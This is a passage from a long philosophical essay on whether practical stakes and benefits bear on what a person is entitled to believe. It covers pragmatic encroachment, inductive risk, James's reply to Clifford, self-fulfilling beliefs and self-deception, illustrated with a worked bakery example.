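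For example, a driver on her way to a shop may treat it as certain that the shop is open. If it then occurs to her that the shop might have closed early, and she can't rule this out, she may treat it only as very likely that the shop is open. This often doesn't change what she does. But if a quick phone call would now be worthwhile, she should make it.

This rule explains Hugo's case and the survey without making knowledge depend on the stakes. Hugo knows the date but is not certain of it by the standard that applies when a painful shock is at stake. In the survey, comparing the two statements draws attention to the small chance that somebody else wrote the book. A drawback is that certainty becomes fragile. If it depended only on which possibilities had come to mind, a baker could become entitled to rely on her plan by refusing to think about what might go wrong. Beddor says that certainty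 also requires knowledge, which ignoring those possibilities does not provide.

Both accounts leave room for acting on a claim without believing it. Beddor imagines Mindy, whose evidence gives snow tomorrow a 1% chance. Someone offers her a bet that pays $1 million if it snows and loses her a penny if it doesn't. She should take the bet, because its expected value is about $10,000, but she should not take it for granted that it will snow.

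### Scientists who accept hypotheses

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner made a similar argument about science. Scientists' work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough. Rudner held that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Scientists should want much stronger evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk", and Axtell's *An inductive risk account of the ethics of belief* applies the idea to belief in general.

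Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever must act. He added that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions. The evidence that a batch of vaccine contains no live polio virus might be strong enough to justify giving it to animals but not to children, so no single verdict would suit both decisions. Rudner had expected the proposal to report probabilities, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that 0.9 is the right figure. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a claim about it.

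Heather Douglas answered Jeffrey in 2000 by pointing to choices scientists make before they have any probability to report. In a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to classify every slide of the rats' livers, including the borderline cases. Later reviewers of the same slides counted different numbers of tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours makes a false alarm more likely, while leaving them out makes it more likely that a real danger will be missed. Jeffrey could ask for a probability for every slide, but scientists make too many small judgments to carry a probability for each one through to the final result. Like Renzo, they have to settle some questions in order to answer others.

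Douglas limits the role of stakes in the same way that Ligertwood does for the courts. The fact that a manufacturer would lose millions if dioxin turned out to be dangerous is not a reason for the manufacturer to think dioxin is safe.

### When modest evidence is enough

If high stakes raise the evidence a person needs, low stakes should reduce it. Suppose the baker is 80% sure that the flour will arrive before six. An unexpected delay would cost her $20. She could avoid that loss by phoning the merchant and preparing for a delay, but the call would take $5 worth of her time. Her expected loss from not phoning is 20% of $20, or $4, so she should treat the delivery as settled. On the day of a wedding order, an unexpected delay would cost her $2,000. At 80% confidence, her expected loss from not phoning is now $400, and she should phone unless she is more than 99.75% sure.

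She can't do this calculation every morning, since it would soon take her more effort than the phone call. Ross and Schroeder suggest judging beliefs by the general procedures that produce them. A good procedure balances saving effort against leading to good decisions.

Low stakes are not enough to justify belief, however. Ross and Schroeder consider the claim that Salvador Dalí's moustache, when he painted *The Persistence of Memory*, was twice as wide as Cleopatra's nose was long when she met Mark Antony. No decision depends on this claim, so if only stakes mattered, a person could believe it without evidence. They therefore still require the evidence to clearly favour a claim over its negation, and argue that forming beliefs without this requirement would leave people with many beliefs that lead to bad decisions. The baker's evidence gives her shop a 30% chance of succeeding, so she may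 not treat its success as settled even if failure would cost her only a dollar.

Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, argue that practical factors can have some influence on belief without justification depending on them. On their view, the evidence may leave a person free either to believe a claim or to suspend judgment, and practical factors can then help decide between the two. At 80%, the baker could reasonably do either about the flour, and a busy morning is a good reason not to dwell on it.

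### How rounding up goes wrong

Treating a likely claim as settled means ignoring the remaining doubt, which is harmful when that doubt should have changed the decision. Suppose an applicant leaves a job interview 80% sure that she will get an offer, treats it as settled and stops applying elsewhere. Continuing to apply would cost her $200 worth of time and give her a 50% chance of another job if she were rejected. If being out of work would cost her $12,000, the expected benefit of continuing is 0.2 × 0.5 × $12,000, or $1,200. But she sees no benefit in it because she has ruled out rejection.

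Rounding a low probability down to zero can do just as much harm. If each application has a 20% chance of success, an applicant who treats every one as a sure rejection will not send any. Ten independent applications would give her an 89% chance of at least one offer.

The errors also add up. The baker plans to open on the first of June. For this to happen, the bank must approve her loan, the landlord must hand over the keys on time, the oven must arrive, the inspector must pass the kitchen and her chosen assistant must accept the job. Suppose each of these has an 80% chance and they are independent. The chance that all five happen is

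0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

If the baker treats each assumption as settled, she will promise her customers a date that she is about twice as likely to miss as to meet. For the whole plan to have an 80% chance, each assumption would need to be about 96% likely. Real assumptions are often related, and if they tend to fail together, the plan's chance is higher than 33%, though never above 80%. The baker can still rely on the assumptions one at a time, for instance by booking an electrician on the assumption that the oven will come. She should go back to the probabilities before she announces the opening.

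This also exposes a weakness in the arrangement Ross and Schroeder describe, which protects people only if they notice when a mistake would have serious consequences. Someone who has ruled out a possibility has little reason to consider its consequences. Clifford's shipowner had dismissed his doubts about the ship by the time the emigrants boarded, so the thought of them drowning was unlikely to make him reconsider.

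### Whether higher stakes destroy knowledge

One odd consequence of encroachment is that if two bakers have the same evidence about a loaf, the one who doesn't care what happens to her customers might know more about it than the one who does. Defenders accept such consequences partly because they think ordinary speakers share their judgments about the bank cases, which researchers can test.

Rose, Machery and colleagues surveyed 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries for *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*. Each person read about a man called Bob, who had either an ordinary deposit to make or an important cheque to cover. In both stories, Bob says he knows the bank will be open on Saturday because it was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier, and he is right. The researchers analysed the answers of the 3,530 people who correctly said whether the deposit was very important.

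When the stakes were low, 85% of participants said that Bob's claim to know was true, compared with 82% when the stakes were high. Some participants might have been adopting Bob's point of view, so the researchers also asked whether he knew or only thought he knew. On this stricter question, 63% said he knew when the stakes were low and 58% when they were high. These differences of three and five percentage points are statistically significant in such a large sample, but much smaller than the switch from knowledge to ignorance that many philosophers had predicted. The stakes had a significant effect on answers to the first question only in Spain, the UK and Japan, and on answers to the stricter one only in Germany and the US.

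Pinillos, in *Bank Cases, Stakes and Normative Facts*, replies that philosophers read into the high-stakes story something other people miss, namely that Bob has too much at stake to assume the bank will be open. Pinillos added a line to each story saying whether, given the stakes, it was appropriate for the couple to assume this. With low stakes, 35 of 49 people said Bob knew the bank would be open, compared with only 5 of 40 with high stakes.

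This is a large effect, but the added line came close to stating that Bob's evidence was not good enough. Pinillos agrees that this line, not the stakes as such, probably influenced participants. The result is better evidence for the link that Fantl and McGrath draw between knowing something and being entitled to rely on it.

Stakes have a clearer effect when researchers ask how much evidence a person needs in order to know something. In an earlier experiment by Pinillos, people typically said that a student would have to proofread an essay twice to know that it had no typos if little depended on it, and five times if a lot did. Rose and colleagues point out that the effect persists if "knows" is replaced by "guesses" or "hopes", so people may only have been saying how much checking was sensible. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* reports a study of 17 populations in 11 countries, in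 which stakes affected how much evidence people said was needed for knowledge, but not whether they credited someone with knowledge when the evidence was fixed.

Dinges and Zakkou (2021), in *Much at stake in knowledge*, asked people whether they would take back a claim to know. Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, repeated one of their experiments with 100 people in each group. Participants imagined saying that they knew the bank would be open on Saturday and then getting a phone call. The claim was taken back by 7% after a call about dinner and watering the plants, 53% after hearing that a late deposit would be a disaster, and 95% after hearing that another branch no longer opened on Saturdays. Shurakov limited a further experiment to people who had chosen to say "I know", and 43% of them still took it back when the stakes rose.

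These results are the strongest evidence for an effect of stakes. But people might refuse to stand by a claim to avoid blame if it turns out to be false, rather than because they have decided they never knew it. Dinges and Zakkou argue against some explanations of this kind.

Even if the effect is real, it may not support encroachment. In another version of Shurakov's experiment, a colleague, Peter, remembered the bank being open, and the participants said that Peter knew it would be open on Saturday. They then learned that they urgently needed to deposit their own pay, and 61% took back the claim about Peter. Nothing had changed for Peter, so on Stanley's view he should have known as much as before. The result fits DeRose's view better, because the stakes had risen for the people talking about Peter.

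## The view that practical benefit can justify believing beyond the evidence

In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, the American philosopher William James describes a climber in the Alps who can escape only by making a dangerous leap. The climber has never made one like it, so he has no evidence that he can. If he is confident, his feet will be steady and he will probably land safely, but if he is afraid, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, jump in despair and fall. James thinks the climber would be wise to believe what he wants to be true. "Believe, and you shall be right, for you shall save yourself," James writes, adding that a climber who doubts will also be right, because he will die.

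James suggests that the climber might hesitate because he has just read Clifford. Clifford could reply that the climber may jump without believing that he will succeed, but James argues that a climber who lacks this belief will jump badly.

### How narrow James's permission is

James's *The Will to Believe* (1896), originally a lecture, is a longer reply to Clifford. James calls a choice between two hypotheses an option, and his argument covers only options that are live, forced and momentous. An option is live if both hypotheses strike the person as real possibilities. It is forced if she cannot avoid choosing. Whether to go out with or without an umbrella is not forced, because she can stay at home. An option is momentous if the opportunity is unique, the stakes are significant and she cannot reverse her decision later. James's example is an invitation to join a North Pole expedition that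 will probably never come again.

James lets a person's hopes and fears decide what she believes only if her intellect cannot settle the question. He argues that leaving the question open is also a choice based on feeling, and that it carries the same risk of missing the truth. He compares someone who does this to a man who keeps putting off a proposal because he isn't sure the woman will prove an angel, and who loses her as surely as if he had married someone else.

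James also disagrees with Clifford about what a thinker should aim at. "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!" are different rules, and someone who cared only about avoiding error could believe nothing. James compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

A version of the action threshold shows how much difference this disagreement can make. Suppose a true belief has value *T*, a false one has value −*F* and suspending judgment has value 0. Believing a claim is then worthwhile at any credence above *F*/(*T* + *F*). The threshold is 0.9 for someone who thinks a false belief is nine times as bad as a true one is good, and 0.5 for someone who weighs them equally. It cannot sensibly go below 0.5. At a threshold of 0.25, for example, the baker would believe both that her shop will succeed, to which she gives a credence of 0.3, and that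 it will fail, to which she gives 0.7. So caring more about truth may let a person believe something she thinks 60% likely, but it does not let the baker believe that her shop will succeed.

James agrees with Clifford that people should wait for the evidence when nothing forces them to choose, which he thinks is the case in nearly all of science. Hardly anyone in 1896, for example, needed a theory of X-rays, which Röntgen had discovered the year before. In his essay on the climber, James says that wishes do not affect the movements of the stars or the facts of history. He also has reservations about Pascal's wager, the argument that the infinite reward of heaven makes belief in God a good bet however unlikely it is that God exists. James thinks a faith adopted after such a calculation would have no soul, and that the wager cannot move a person for whom the hypothesis is dead.

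The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* reads James as objecting to a ban on belief when the evidence favours neither side. On this reading, he accepts that a person must follow the evidence once most of it favours one side. The baker's evidence does favour one side, since it makes failure 70% likely. Only James's argument about the climber can help her, because her confidence might change the odds.

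### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

A belief is self-fulfilling if holding it raises the chance that it is true. In one of James's examples, a person assumes that a new acquaintance likes him, so he behaves warmly and the acquaintance comes to like him. In another, a few bandits can rob a whole train because each passenger expects to fight alone. If every passenger expected the others to resist with him, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains. James also mentions suitors who win women by refusing to believe that they can fail. This is a poor example, since such a man is also likely to ignore a woman's refusal.

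One critic objects that any rule limiting belief, including James's own, might prevent people from reaching some truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that James has particular kinds of truth in mind, such as those that cannot become true unless someone believes them first.

To see whether such beliefs go beyond the evidence, suppose the climber's chance of landing safely depends on his credence that he will. The chance is 90% if his credence is at least 0.5, and 10% if it is lower. Only credences of 0.9 and 0.1 match the chance that results. A credence of 0.6 is too low, because his chance is then 90%, and a credence of 0.4 is too high, because his chance is then 10%.

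The climber's evidence does not favour a confidence of 0.9 over 0.1, because either would be correct if he adopted it. He wants to live, so he has good reason to adopt 0.9, and doing so does not exceed his evidence. Someone who insists on matching confidence to evidence can therefore agree that he should be confident, even though James offers the climber as a counterexample to Clifford.

James's own climber is in a worse position, because he doesn't know how much confidence will help. If the gap is too wide for anyone to jump, believing he can cross it will not save him.

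The example also doesn't support certainty. If the climber has a credence of 1 that he will make the leap, his chance of success is still 90%, so his credence is ten points too high. This does no harm if the leap is his only way out. But suppose a rescue party has a 95% chance of reaching him before dark. He would wait if his credence were 0.9, but if he were certain he would jump, doubling his risk of dying from 5% to 10%.

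The train example is different again, because one passenger cannot change the outcome by himself. If he is the only one who becomes sure that everyone will rise, he will stand up alone and the bandits will shoot him.

### What certainty could be worth to the baker

In the bakery, confidence might have a more gradual effect. Suppose the baker's chance of success is

0.18 + 0.4*q*,

perhaps because surer bakers work longer hours and give up less easily. These numbers are invented, and only experiments can show how much confidence helps in fact. A credence fits if it equals the chance that it produces, so

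*q* = 0.18 + 0.4*q*,

which gives *q* = 0.18/0.6 = 0.30. This is the only credence that fits.

Other credences are wrong, but some of them are profitable. As before, success is worth $100,000 to her and failure costs her $50,000.

| Her credence | Her actual chance | Expected value of opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −$5,000 |
| 0.34 | 0.32 | −$2,600 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | $7,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.54 | $31,000 |
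| 1 | 0.58 | $37,000 |

With a credence of 0.30, she stays in her job and gains nothing. With full certainty, she opens the shop, has a 58% chance of success and gains $37,000 on average. Her certainty raises her chance of success by 28 percentage points, but her credence is still 42 points higher than that chance. A little overconfidence would not have helped, because at a credence of 0.34 she is just above the one-third threshold and opens the shop, but her chance of success is still too low for it to make money on average. For that, she needs a credence above about 0.38.

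The baker's case is a much better argument for unwarranted certainty than the climber's leap, because no accurate credence would do her as much good. For the same reason, she cannot keep the benefit if she thinks clearly about it. If she works out that her chance is 58% and lowers her credence to match, her chance falls to about 41%. If she lowers her credence again to match, her chance falls to about 34%, and if she carries on she ends up back at 30%. If the climber did the same calculation with a credence of 0.9, he would have no reason to change it.

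News can do the same damage. If a discouraging survey brought her confidence from certainty back to 0.30 after she had signed the lease, the expected value of her shop would fall by $42,000.

But certainty may affect more than her work. A baker who is sure of success has no reason to keep money in reserve in case she fails. Suppose she spends her reserve on fittings that add nothing to her chance of success, so that failure now costs her $150,000. The expected value of opening is then

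0.58 × $100,000 − 0.42 × $150,000 = −$5,000.

She is still 28 percentage points more likely to succeed than a baker with an accurate credence, but she would have been better off staying in her job. The gain from certainty disappears once failure costs more than about $138,000, so whether certainty is good for her depends on whether she can prepare for failure while believing it is impossible.

### Judging beliefs by their consequences

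Rinard (2017), in *No Exception for Belief*, gives practical benefit a much larger role than James did. She imagines that you are given a book about happiness and a machine with three buttons. One button takes you to a rainforest, another plays a favourite CD, and the third makes you believe in an afterlife, although your evidence is strongly against it. According to the book, time in nature, music and belief in an afterlife are all associated with happiness. Most people would agree that it can be rational to go to the rainforest and listen to the music. Rinard argues that it can be rational to believe in the afterlife for the same reason.

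Rinard's principle of Equal Treatment holds that whatever makes it rational to wear a raincoat or mow the lawn also makes it rational to hold a belief. If wearing a raincoat is rational when it has the highest expected value, then a belief is rational when holding it has the highest expected value. Evidence still matters, because true beliefs are usually more useful than false ones. For example, a person who wants to hear a talk needs to be right about when and where it is. Rinard compares always following the evidence to always singing in tune, which is normally sensible, but not if a tyrant will torture the singer unless he sings off key.

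Rinard argues that this theory is simpler than one with a special rule for belief, and that it explains why some optimism seems reasonable. One of her examples is a seriously ill patient who knows she is more likely to survive if she believes she will. But such a patient may be like the climber. Suppose her chance of recovery is 70% if she is hopeful and 40% if she is not. If she is hopeful and puts her chance at 70%, her estimate is accurate, and anyone who favours following the evidence can approve of it. Only a patient who is sure she will recover needs Rinard's principle to justify her belief, and her position is like the baker's.

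One objection to Equal Treatment is that it approves of wishful thinking. Rinard replies that believing what we wish were true often isn't good for us. She wishes she would sprout wings if she jumped off her roof, but believing it would be disastrous. The bakery example supports this reply. The expected value of the baker's certainty includes the money she loses because of it, so if expected value is the test, Equal Treatment implies that she should be certain only when she keeps her reserve. Rinard also accepts the stranger consequence that it would be rational to believe a contradiction if a trustworthy and powerful being promised everyone bliss in return.

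In practice, somebody has to work out what a belief will lead to. The baker needs the accurate figure of 58% to calculate that certainty is worth $37,000, and once she is certain she will no longer accept that figure. So she can make the calculation before she presses the button, but she can't easily check it afterwards.

### Resolving to do what one will probably fail to do

Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, defends believing against the evidence only when the belief is about one's own future actions. For example, a smoker decides to quit. She throws away her cigarettes, tells her family that she won't smoke any more and moves her restaurant booking to the non-smoking section. But she has read that most people who quit for good have tried several times before, often eight to ten, and she has no reason to think she is different. If she believes she will succeed this time,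 she believes against the evidence.

Marušić argues that the smoker's decision to quit is not serious if she doesn't believe she will succeed. "I've decided to quit, but I'll probably fail" suggests a lack of resolve, and someone who expects to go on smoking has little reason to change her booking. Couples who know the divorce rate face the same problem when they promise to stay together for life. Promising only to try doesn't solve it, which Marušić illustrates in *Evidence Agency and Bad Faith*, an interview with 3:16 AM, by imagining saying "I promise to try to be faithful to you" to the person one loves.

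Marušić answers that even if the smoker and her doctor have the same evidence, the doctor can only predict whether she will quit, while she can decide to. If quitting is up to her and it makes sense for her to decide to quit, she should believe that she will. Something is up to her, in his sense, if she can fail only by ceasing to try. Quitting smoking meets this condition, but getting into Yale Law School does not, because an applicant can do her best and still lose to better candidates. Marušić points out that the existence of God is not up to anyone either, so this argument does not support the religious belief that interested James most.

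On this view, the baker is entitled to believe she will get up at four every working day for three years, even if most people who resolve to do this give up. But she isn't entitled to believe the shop will succeed, because that also depends on her customers.

The smoker's belief is good for little else, as a bet shows. Suppose that only a fifth of smokers like her go a year without smoking, and a friend lets her bet $1,000 at even odds that she will. If she relies on her belief, she will expect to win $1,000. On the evidence, she would lose $600 on average, unless the bet itself helped her to quit. Her doctor would tell her to refuse, and that seems right. Marušić gives her a good reason to speak and plan like someone who is going to quit, but she probably should not use the belief to decide how to bet.

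*The Promising Puzzle* offers a less radical solution. It argues that promising against the evidence is morally wrong, but that people often have evidence that they will succeed where many others have failed. Marušić describes his smoker as having nothing that sets her apart, but a real smoker might know that she has kept harder resolutions before.

### Perseverance after bad news

In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) object that hardly any long and difficult project is up to us in Marušić's sense. If publishers keep rejecting a novelist's book, she knows that she can go on writing, but not whether more effort will be enough.

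Morton and Paul argue that people often give up because they lose confidence rather than willpower. Losing confidence can be reasonable, because setbacks are evidence that a project may fail. Most successful novelists are rejected many times first, but so are far more writers who never succeed. A person who switched whenever another option had a higher expected value would therefore abandon most difficult projects after a series of setbacks. But if she refused to reconsider, she would miss both the feedback she needs to improve and the signs that she ought to stop.

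Morton and Paul suggest that committing to a project can change how much evidence a person requires before losing confidence in it. An observer might think the bakery much less likely to succeed after one bad month, while the committed baker waits for three. The benefits of persevering affect only the standard by which she judges the sales figures, and she does not treat them as evidence that the shop will succeed. Morton and Paul set a limit on this, because some people persevere out of delusional optimism and ought to quit.

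Suppose that after one bad month the observer puts the shop's chance of success at 0.10, while the baker still puts it at 0.30. She has a good job offer but must accept it now. If she carries on for two more months and then fails, she will be $28,000 worse off than if she had closed and taken the job. If the shop succeeds, she will be $100,000 better off. Carrying on is the better bet if the chance of success is above 28,000/128,000, or about 0.22, so she stays open, whereas the observer would close. If the evidence reasonably allows both estimates, neither is making a mistake. If it supports only 0.10, staying open leaves her $15,200 worse off on average than taking the job.

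The defence therefore works only if one body of evidence can reasonably support more than one level of confidence, as Quanbeck and Worsnip hold about believing and suspending judgment. It also depends on how much a person can lose without serious harm. Morton and Paul think that people who live in poverty or face severe discrimination may do better to respond more readily to bad news. A baker with two years' savings can afford to wait through three bad months, but one who is behind with her rent probably can't. Even for the first baker, the argument supports only losing confidence slowly, not being certain.

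### Reasons to hold a belief and reasons to want it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that believing without enough evidence can be both moral and rational. In its example, aliens will destroy humanity unless Clifford believes a claim for which he has too little evidence, and they give him pills that will make him believe it for 24 hours. Clifford should obviously take a pill, and even evidentialists, who think that only evidence can make a belief rational, can agree. In their view, saving humanity is an excellent reason for him to make himself believe the claim, but not a reason to think it is true. On the same view, the $37,000 gives the baker a reason to want certainty but doesn't justify it.

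Thomas Kelly argued in 2002 that benefits cannot make a belief rational, because a belief's rationality depends on what the person bases it on, and nobody can base a belief on its benefits. The benefits may lead someone to look for evidence, but if she then comes to believe the claim, her belief rests on the evidence she found. Rinard replies that some religious people say they base their faith on the meaning it brings to their lives. She also cites the philosopher Roger White, who as a child chose to believe there were no monsters under his bed because this would make his life easier.

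These examples make it plausible that people sometimes believe things for the benefits, but they don't prove it. White, for instance, also had plenty of evidence that there were no monsters. *Believing for Practical Reasons* (2019) acknowledges that earlier replies to this kind of argument assume that people can believe something without evidence. If Kelly is right, the benefit of certainty can't make the baker's belief rational, but he has not shown that she would be wrong to press a button that made her certain.

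Nishi Shah's 2006 argument is based on how people make up their minds. When someone asks herself whether to believe a claim, she soon finds herself asking whether it is true. If the baker wonders whether to believe that her shop will succeed, she looks at the rents and the foot traffic. Rinard replies that this assumes what Shah needs to prove, because a person at the machine may know that there is no afterlife and still ask whether she should believe in one.

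Rinard is right that this question makes sense. But the person at the machine is deciding whether to press a button, and Shah can agree that benefits matter to that decision. Shah's account describes ordinary thinking well and helps explain why the baker can't become certain just by reminding herself that certainty is useful. But it doesn't show that her certainty would be irrational if she acquired it another way.

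Rinard's *Against the New Evidentialists* (2015) objects more generally that evidentialists' conditions for counting as a reason are so strict that benefits would not count as reasons for action either. Both sides agree that a benefit can be a reason to act, so the conditions must be too strict.

On a compromise view, the baker's certainty would be irrational as a response to her evidence but rational as a means to her ends. Rinard rejects this because a standard that gives conflicting answers cannot guide anyone. But people handle conflicting standards in other situations. A father who lets his daughter win at chess has a good reason to make a move that is bad by the standards of the game, and he has no trouble deciding what to do.

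Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, raises the separate problem of how the two kinds of reason could combine. A person should suspend judgment when the evidence for and against a claim is equally strong, but she may choose either of two restaurants when her practical reasons for each are equally strong. Anyone who thinks that both kinds of reason bear on belief has to explain what she should do when a tie involves some of each. This problem counts against weighing evidence and benefits on a single scale, but not against the compromise, which keeps them apart.

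*Reasons and Belief* (2024) warns that philosophers who are careless about different kinds of reason risk merely verbal disputes. Much of the dispute about the baker is verbal, because both sides can accept that certainty would be worth $37,000 to her and that her chance would be 58%. Suppose a lender asks why she is so sure, and she answers that being sure makes her work harder. If he accepts the formula, her answer is evidence that should raise his estimate of her chance from 30% to 58%. It gives him no reason to go higher, however much she gains by being certain.

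## The view that conviction can be separated from belief

Certainty was worth $37,000 to the baker because a baker who is more certain works harder. But the harder work might come from her conviction, meaning her feeling and resolve, rather than from her credence, in which case she could have full conviction and still know her odds.

To see what she would gain, write *c* for the strength of her conviction, from 0 to 1, and suppose her chance of success is now

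0.18 + 0.4*c*.

With full conviction, her chance of success is 0.58. Her credence no longer affects her work, so it can be 0.58, which is accurate. The shop is still worth $37,000 to her on average. Because she knows she has a 42% chance of failing, she also keeps in reserve some money that a baker certain of success might spend.

Even a partial separation would help. Suppose she can't feel more than 0.3 surer than she is, so that *c* = *q* + 0.3, where *q* is her credence. Her chance is then

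0.18 + 0.4(*q* + 0.3) = 0.30 + 0.4*q*,

and the credence that fits is 0.30/0.6, or 0.5. She has a 50% chance, she knows it, and the shop is worth $25,000 to her.

All this assumes that conviction has the effects usually credited to certainty, and that people can raise their conviction without raising their credence. Nate Soares now thinks they can, but he used to recommend deliberate self-deception instead.

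### Soares's mental compartments

In *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014), Soares, who works on the risks of artificial intelligence, described using beliefs he knew to be false or exaggerated. One was "Nothing is Beyond My Grasp". He thought it moderately likely that he could eventually understand any idea another person had thought of, since human brains are much alike. But when a technical subject overwhelmed him, he entered what he called a mental compartment, where he treated the claim as 100% certain.

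Another was "My Willpower Does Not Deplete". Soares thought that willpower does run out, but he repeated the slogan whenever he was tempted to stop studying. It worked better for him than telling himself, more accurately, that his willpower had not run out yet. He still stopped when he was really tired, so the slogan mainly kept him from stopping too early.

By his account, the compartments helped him face work that would otherwise have been too daunting. He drew only on his own experience and said other people's results might differ. He also warned that beliefs could leak out of their compartments, and advised readers to keep checking them against what they really believed.

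He went further with one belief, which he did not compartmentalize. He had decided to work on preventing a disaster from advanced AI, which he thought was probably decades away, though he was very unsure. Such a distant danger did little to motivate him, so he made himself feel that there was a hard deadline in 15 years. This belief influenced everything he did without thinking. He advised others against the technique, which he said could cause guilt and intense stress. A baker who used it to feel certain that her shop would succeed would still know on reflection that it might fail, but she would go by her gut when she ordered flour on a busy morning.

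Soares has since disowned the article. In a note at the top, he says that he was not yet skilled enough to keep the good and discard the bad, and that readers can get all the benefits without making their beliefs less accurate. When he wrote the article, he had found no effective alternative. His change of mind is some evidence that people can learn to do without self-deception, but like his original claim, it rests only on his observation of himself.

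### Choosing to be wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, argues in *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)* (2007) that nobody can rationally choose a useful false belief. To choose well, a person would have to know what would happen with and without the belief, which requires an accurate view of the world. Once she has that view, she can't just drop it, any more than she can decide to believe that the sky is green. She would have to forget what she knew and then forget that she had forgotten it, like the characters in George Orwell's *1984*. If she never gets an accurate view, she can't tell whether the false belief would be useful.

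Yudkowsky's example is a driver who overrates his own skill, so he worries less than other people and doesn't wear a seat belt. Whether his peace of mind is worth the danger depends on how likely he is to crash, and therefore on how well he really drives. He can't judge this without finding out how well he drives, but if he finds out that he drives badly, he can't go back to being carefree.

Rinard's imaginary machine avoids this problem, because a person can do the calculation first and then press a button that changes her belief. Real people have slower methods. Pascal's advice to people who wanted to believe in God but couldn't was to act as believers do, for example by taking holy water and having masses said, and to expect belief to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes an atheist who sets out to acquire faith because it seems the best bet.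 Once she believes, she may even remember her plan and decide that God's grace led her to the truth by a misguided route. In another example, an official forges diary entries to hide her part in something illegal. When investigators question her a year later, she has forgotten the forgery and believes the diary.

Neither woman has to hold contradictory beliefs at any one time, so Yudkowsky goes too far when he says it is too late for self-deception once a person knows the truth. But these methods are slow, and they work by making people lose track of their evidence. The baker might avoid the local trade figures and spend her evenings with her enthusiastic friend until her credence rose to 0.9. By then she would no longer see why she needed a reserve. If she saw this coming, she could put the money in an account that only her sister can open. This would protect her from the mistake she foresaw,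 but not from others, such as taking a second lease when the shop next door falls vacant.

Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't apply to beliefs that people have never examined. A baker who has always been sure she will succeed never chose to deceive herself, and her certainty may be doing her good. Yudkowsky accepts that ignorant people may be happier, but replies that his readers can't become like them. That is probably true of someone who has already worked out that her odds are 30%. It doesn't show that this baker would benefit from learning her odds. Whether she would depends on the decisions she still has to make.

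One person can also know the truth while another benefits from not knowing it. A coach might know that a swimmer's rivals are faster and keep their times from her. The swimmer could even ask for this in advance if she has learned that she swims better without the figures. Her choice would be informed by past races, though she still wouldn't know her odds in this one. This leaves her ignorant rather than certain, which is safer because she is aware of her ignorance and won't bet heavily on herself.

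### Whether self-deception works on demand and stays contained

If deceiving oneself were like deceiving someone else, a self-deceiver would have to know the truth while believing the opposite, and fall for a trick she knew she was playing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a few philosophers have concluded from this that self-deception is impossible. Most think it happens often and try to explain it differently. Some divide the mind into parts, so that one part can hide its intentions from another, but critics object that this picture of the mind is itself puzzling.

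The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks self-deception needs no intention to deceive. A person wants something to be true, the wish biases how she treats the evidence, and she ends up with a false belief that her evidence doesn't support. For example, Allison believes that her daughter has no learning difficulties, although most of the evidence suggests otherwise, and she hasn't set out to fool herself. If most self-deception is like this, it is common but hard to use as a tool, because it works only on people who think they are judging the evidence fairly. The baker can't deceive herself this way on purpose when she wants to work harder.

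Mele also offers an explanation of why people deceive themselves about some things and not others. In the encyclopedia's example, Josh loves a certain chocolate and would hate to learn that its maker exploits farmers. Wrongly believing that the chocolate is fine would do him little harm, so he needs a lot of evidence to believe otherwise. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation and stood to lose his credibility, he would take the evidence more seriously. This suggests that people deceive themselves less when they expect a mistake to harm them. That does not protect other people, such as the farmers harmed by Josh's mistake or the emigrants harmed by the shipowner's.

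A false belief about a small matter can also lead to others. Julia Galef, author of *The Scout Mindset*, gave an example in a 2021 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A man convinces himself that he is more attractive and likeable than he is. To explain why so few women want to date him, he decides that women are shallow and only want rich men. When people disagree, he concludes that they are just saying what is socially acceptable. Each new belief makes sense given the one before, so he is unlikely to notice what has happened. Similarly, a baker who was certain of success might blame a slow January on her assistant.

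People can keep a false belief from being contradicted by avoiding the facts, but this has drawbacks too. The encyclopedia describes Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results and rushes off when her teacher tries to talk to her. Philosophers disagree about whether people like Ellen really believe what they say. Either way, she misses the information she needs to improve, as would a baker who protected her certainty by no longer looking at her accounts.

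Soares's compartments were probably safer because he never fully believed what was in them. He wrote that he could act as if he believed these things, and that this was enough. If so, the benefits didn't depend on his being deceived, and he was already close to the view he holds now.

### Conviction without the prediction

Soares now asks people to imagine two swimmers before a ten-person race. One knows she has a 17% chance of winning. The other has ignored the odds and is certain he will win. People usually expect the second swimmer to push himself harder and be less likely to despair if he falls behind. Soares agrees that the second swimmer's state of mind is useful, but says it consists of feelings such as excitement and focus, not of a prediction. The first swimmer can have the same feelings and still know she will probably lose.

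The two would then swim equally hard but bet differently. If someone offered each of them an even $100 bet on winning, the certain swimmer would accept and the other would refuse, because on average she would lose $66.

One reader who replied to *Dark Arts of Rationality* thought the benefits Soares described came from where people direct their attention. Soares had imagined a musician who wants to be a rock star but makes better music when she plays for its own sake. The reader argued that someone who keeps thinking about a distant goal gets distracted, and loses heart because she sees no immediate progress. In the reader's view, the musician should concentrate on the music and change course only if it stops being the best way to reach her goal. Likewise, at four in the morning the baker doesn't need any particular view of her chances. She can think about the dough and review the odds every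 three months.

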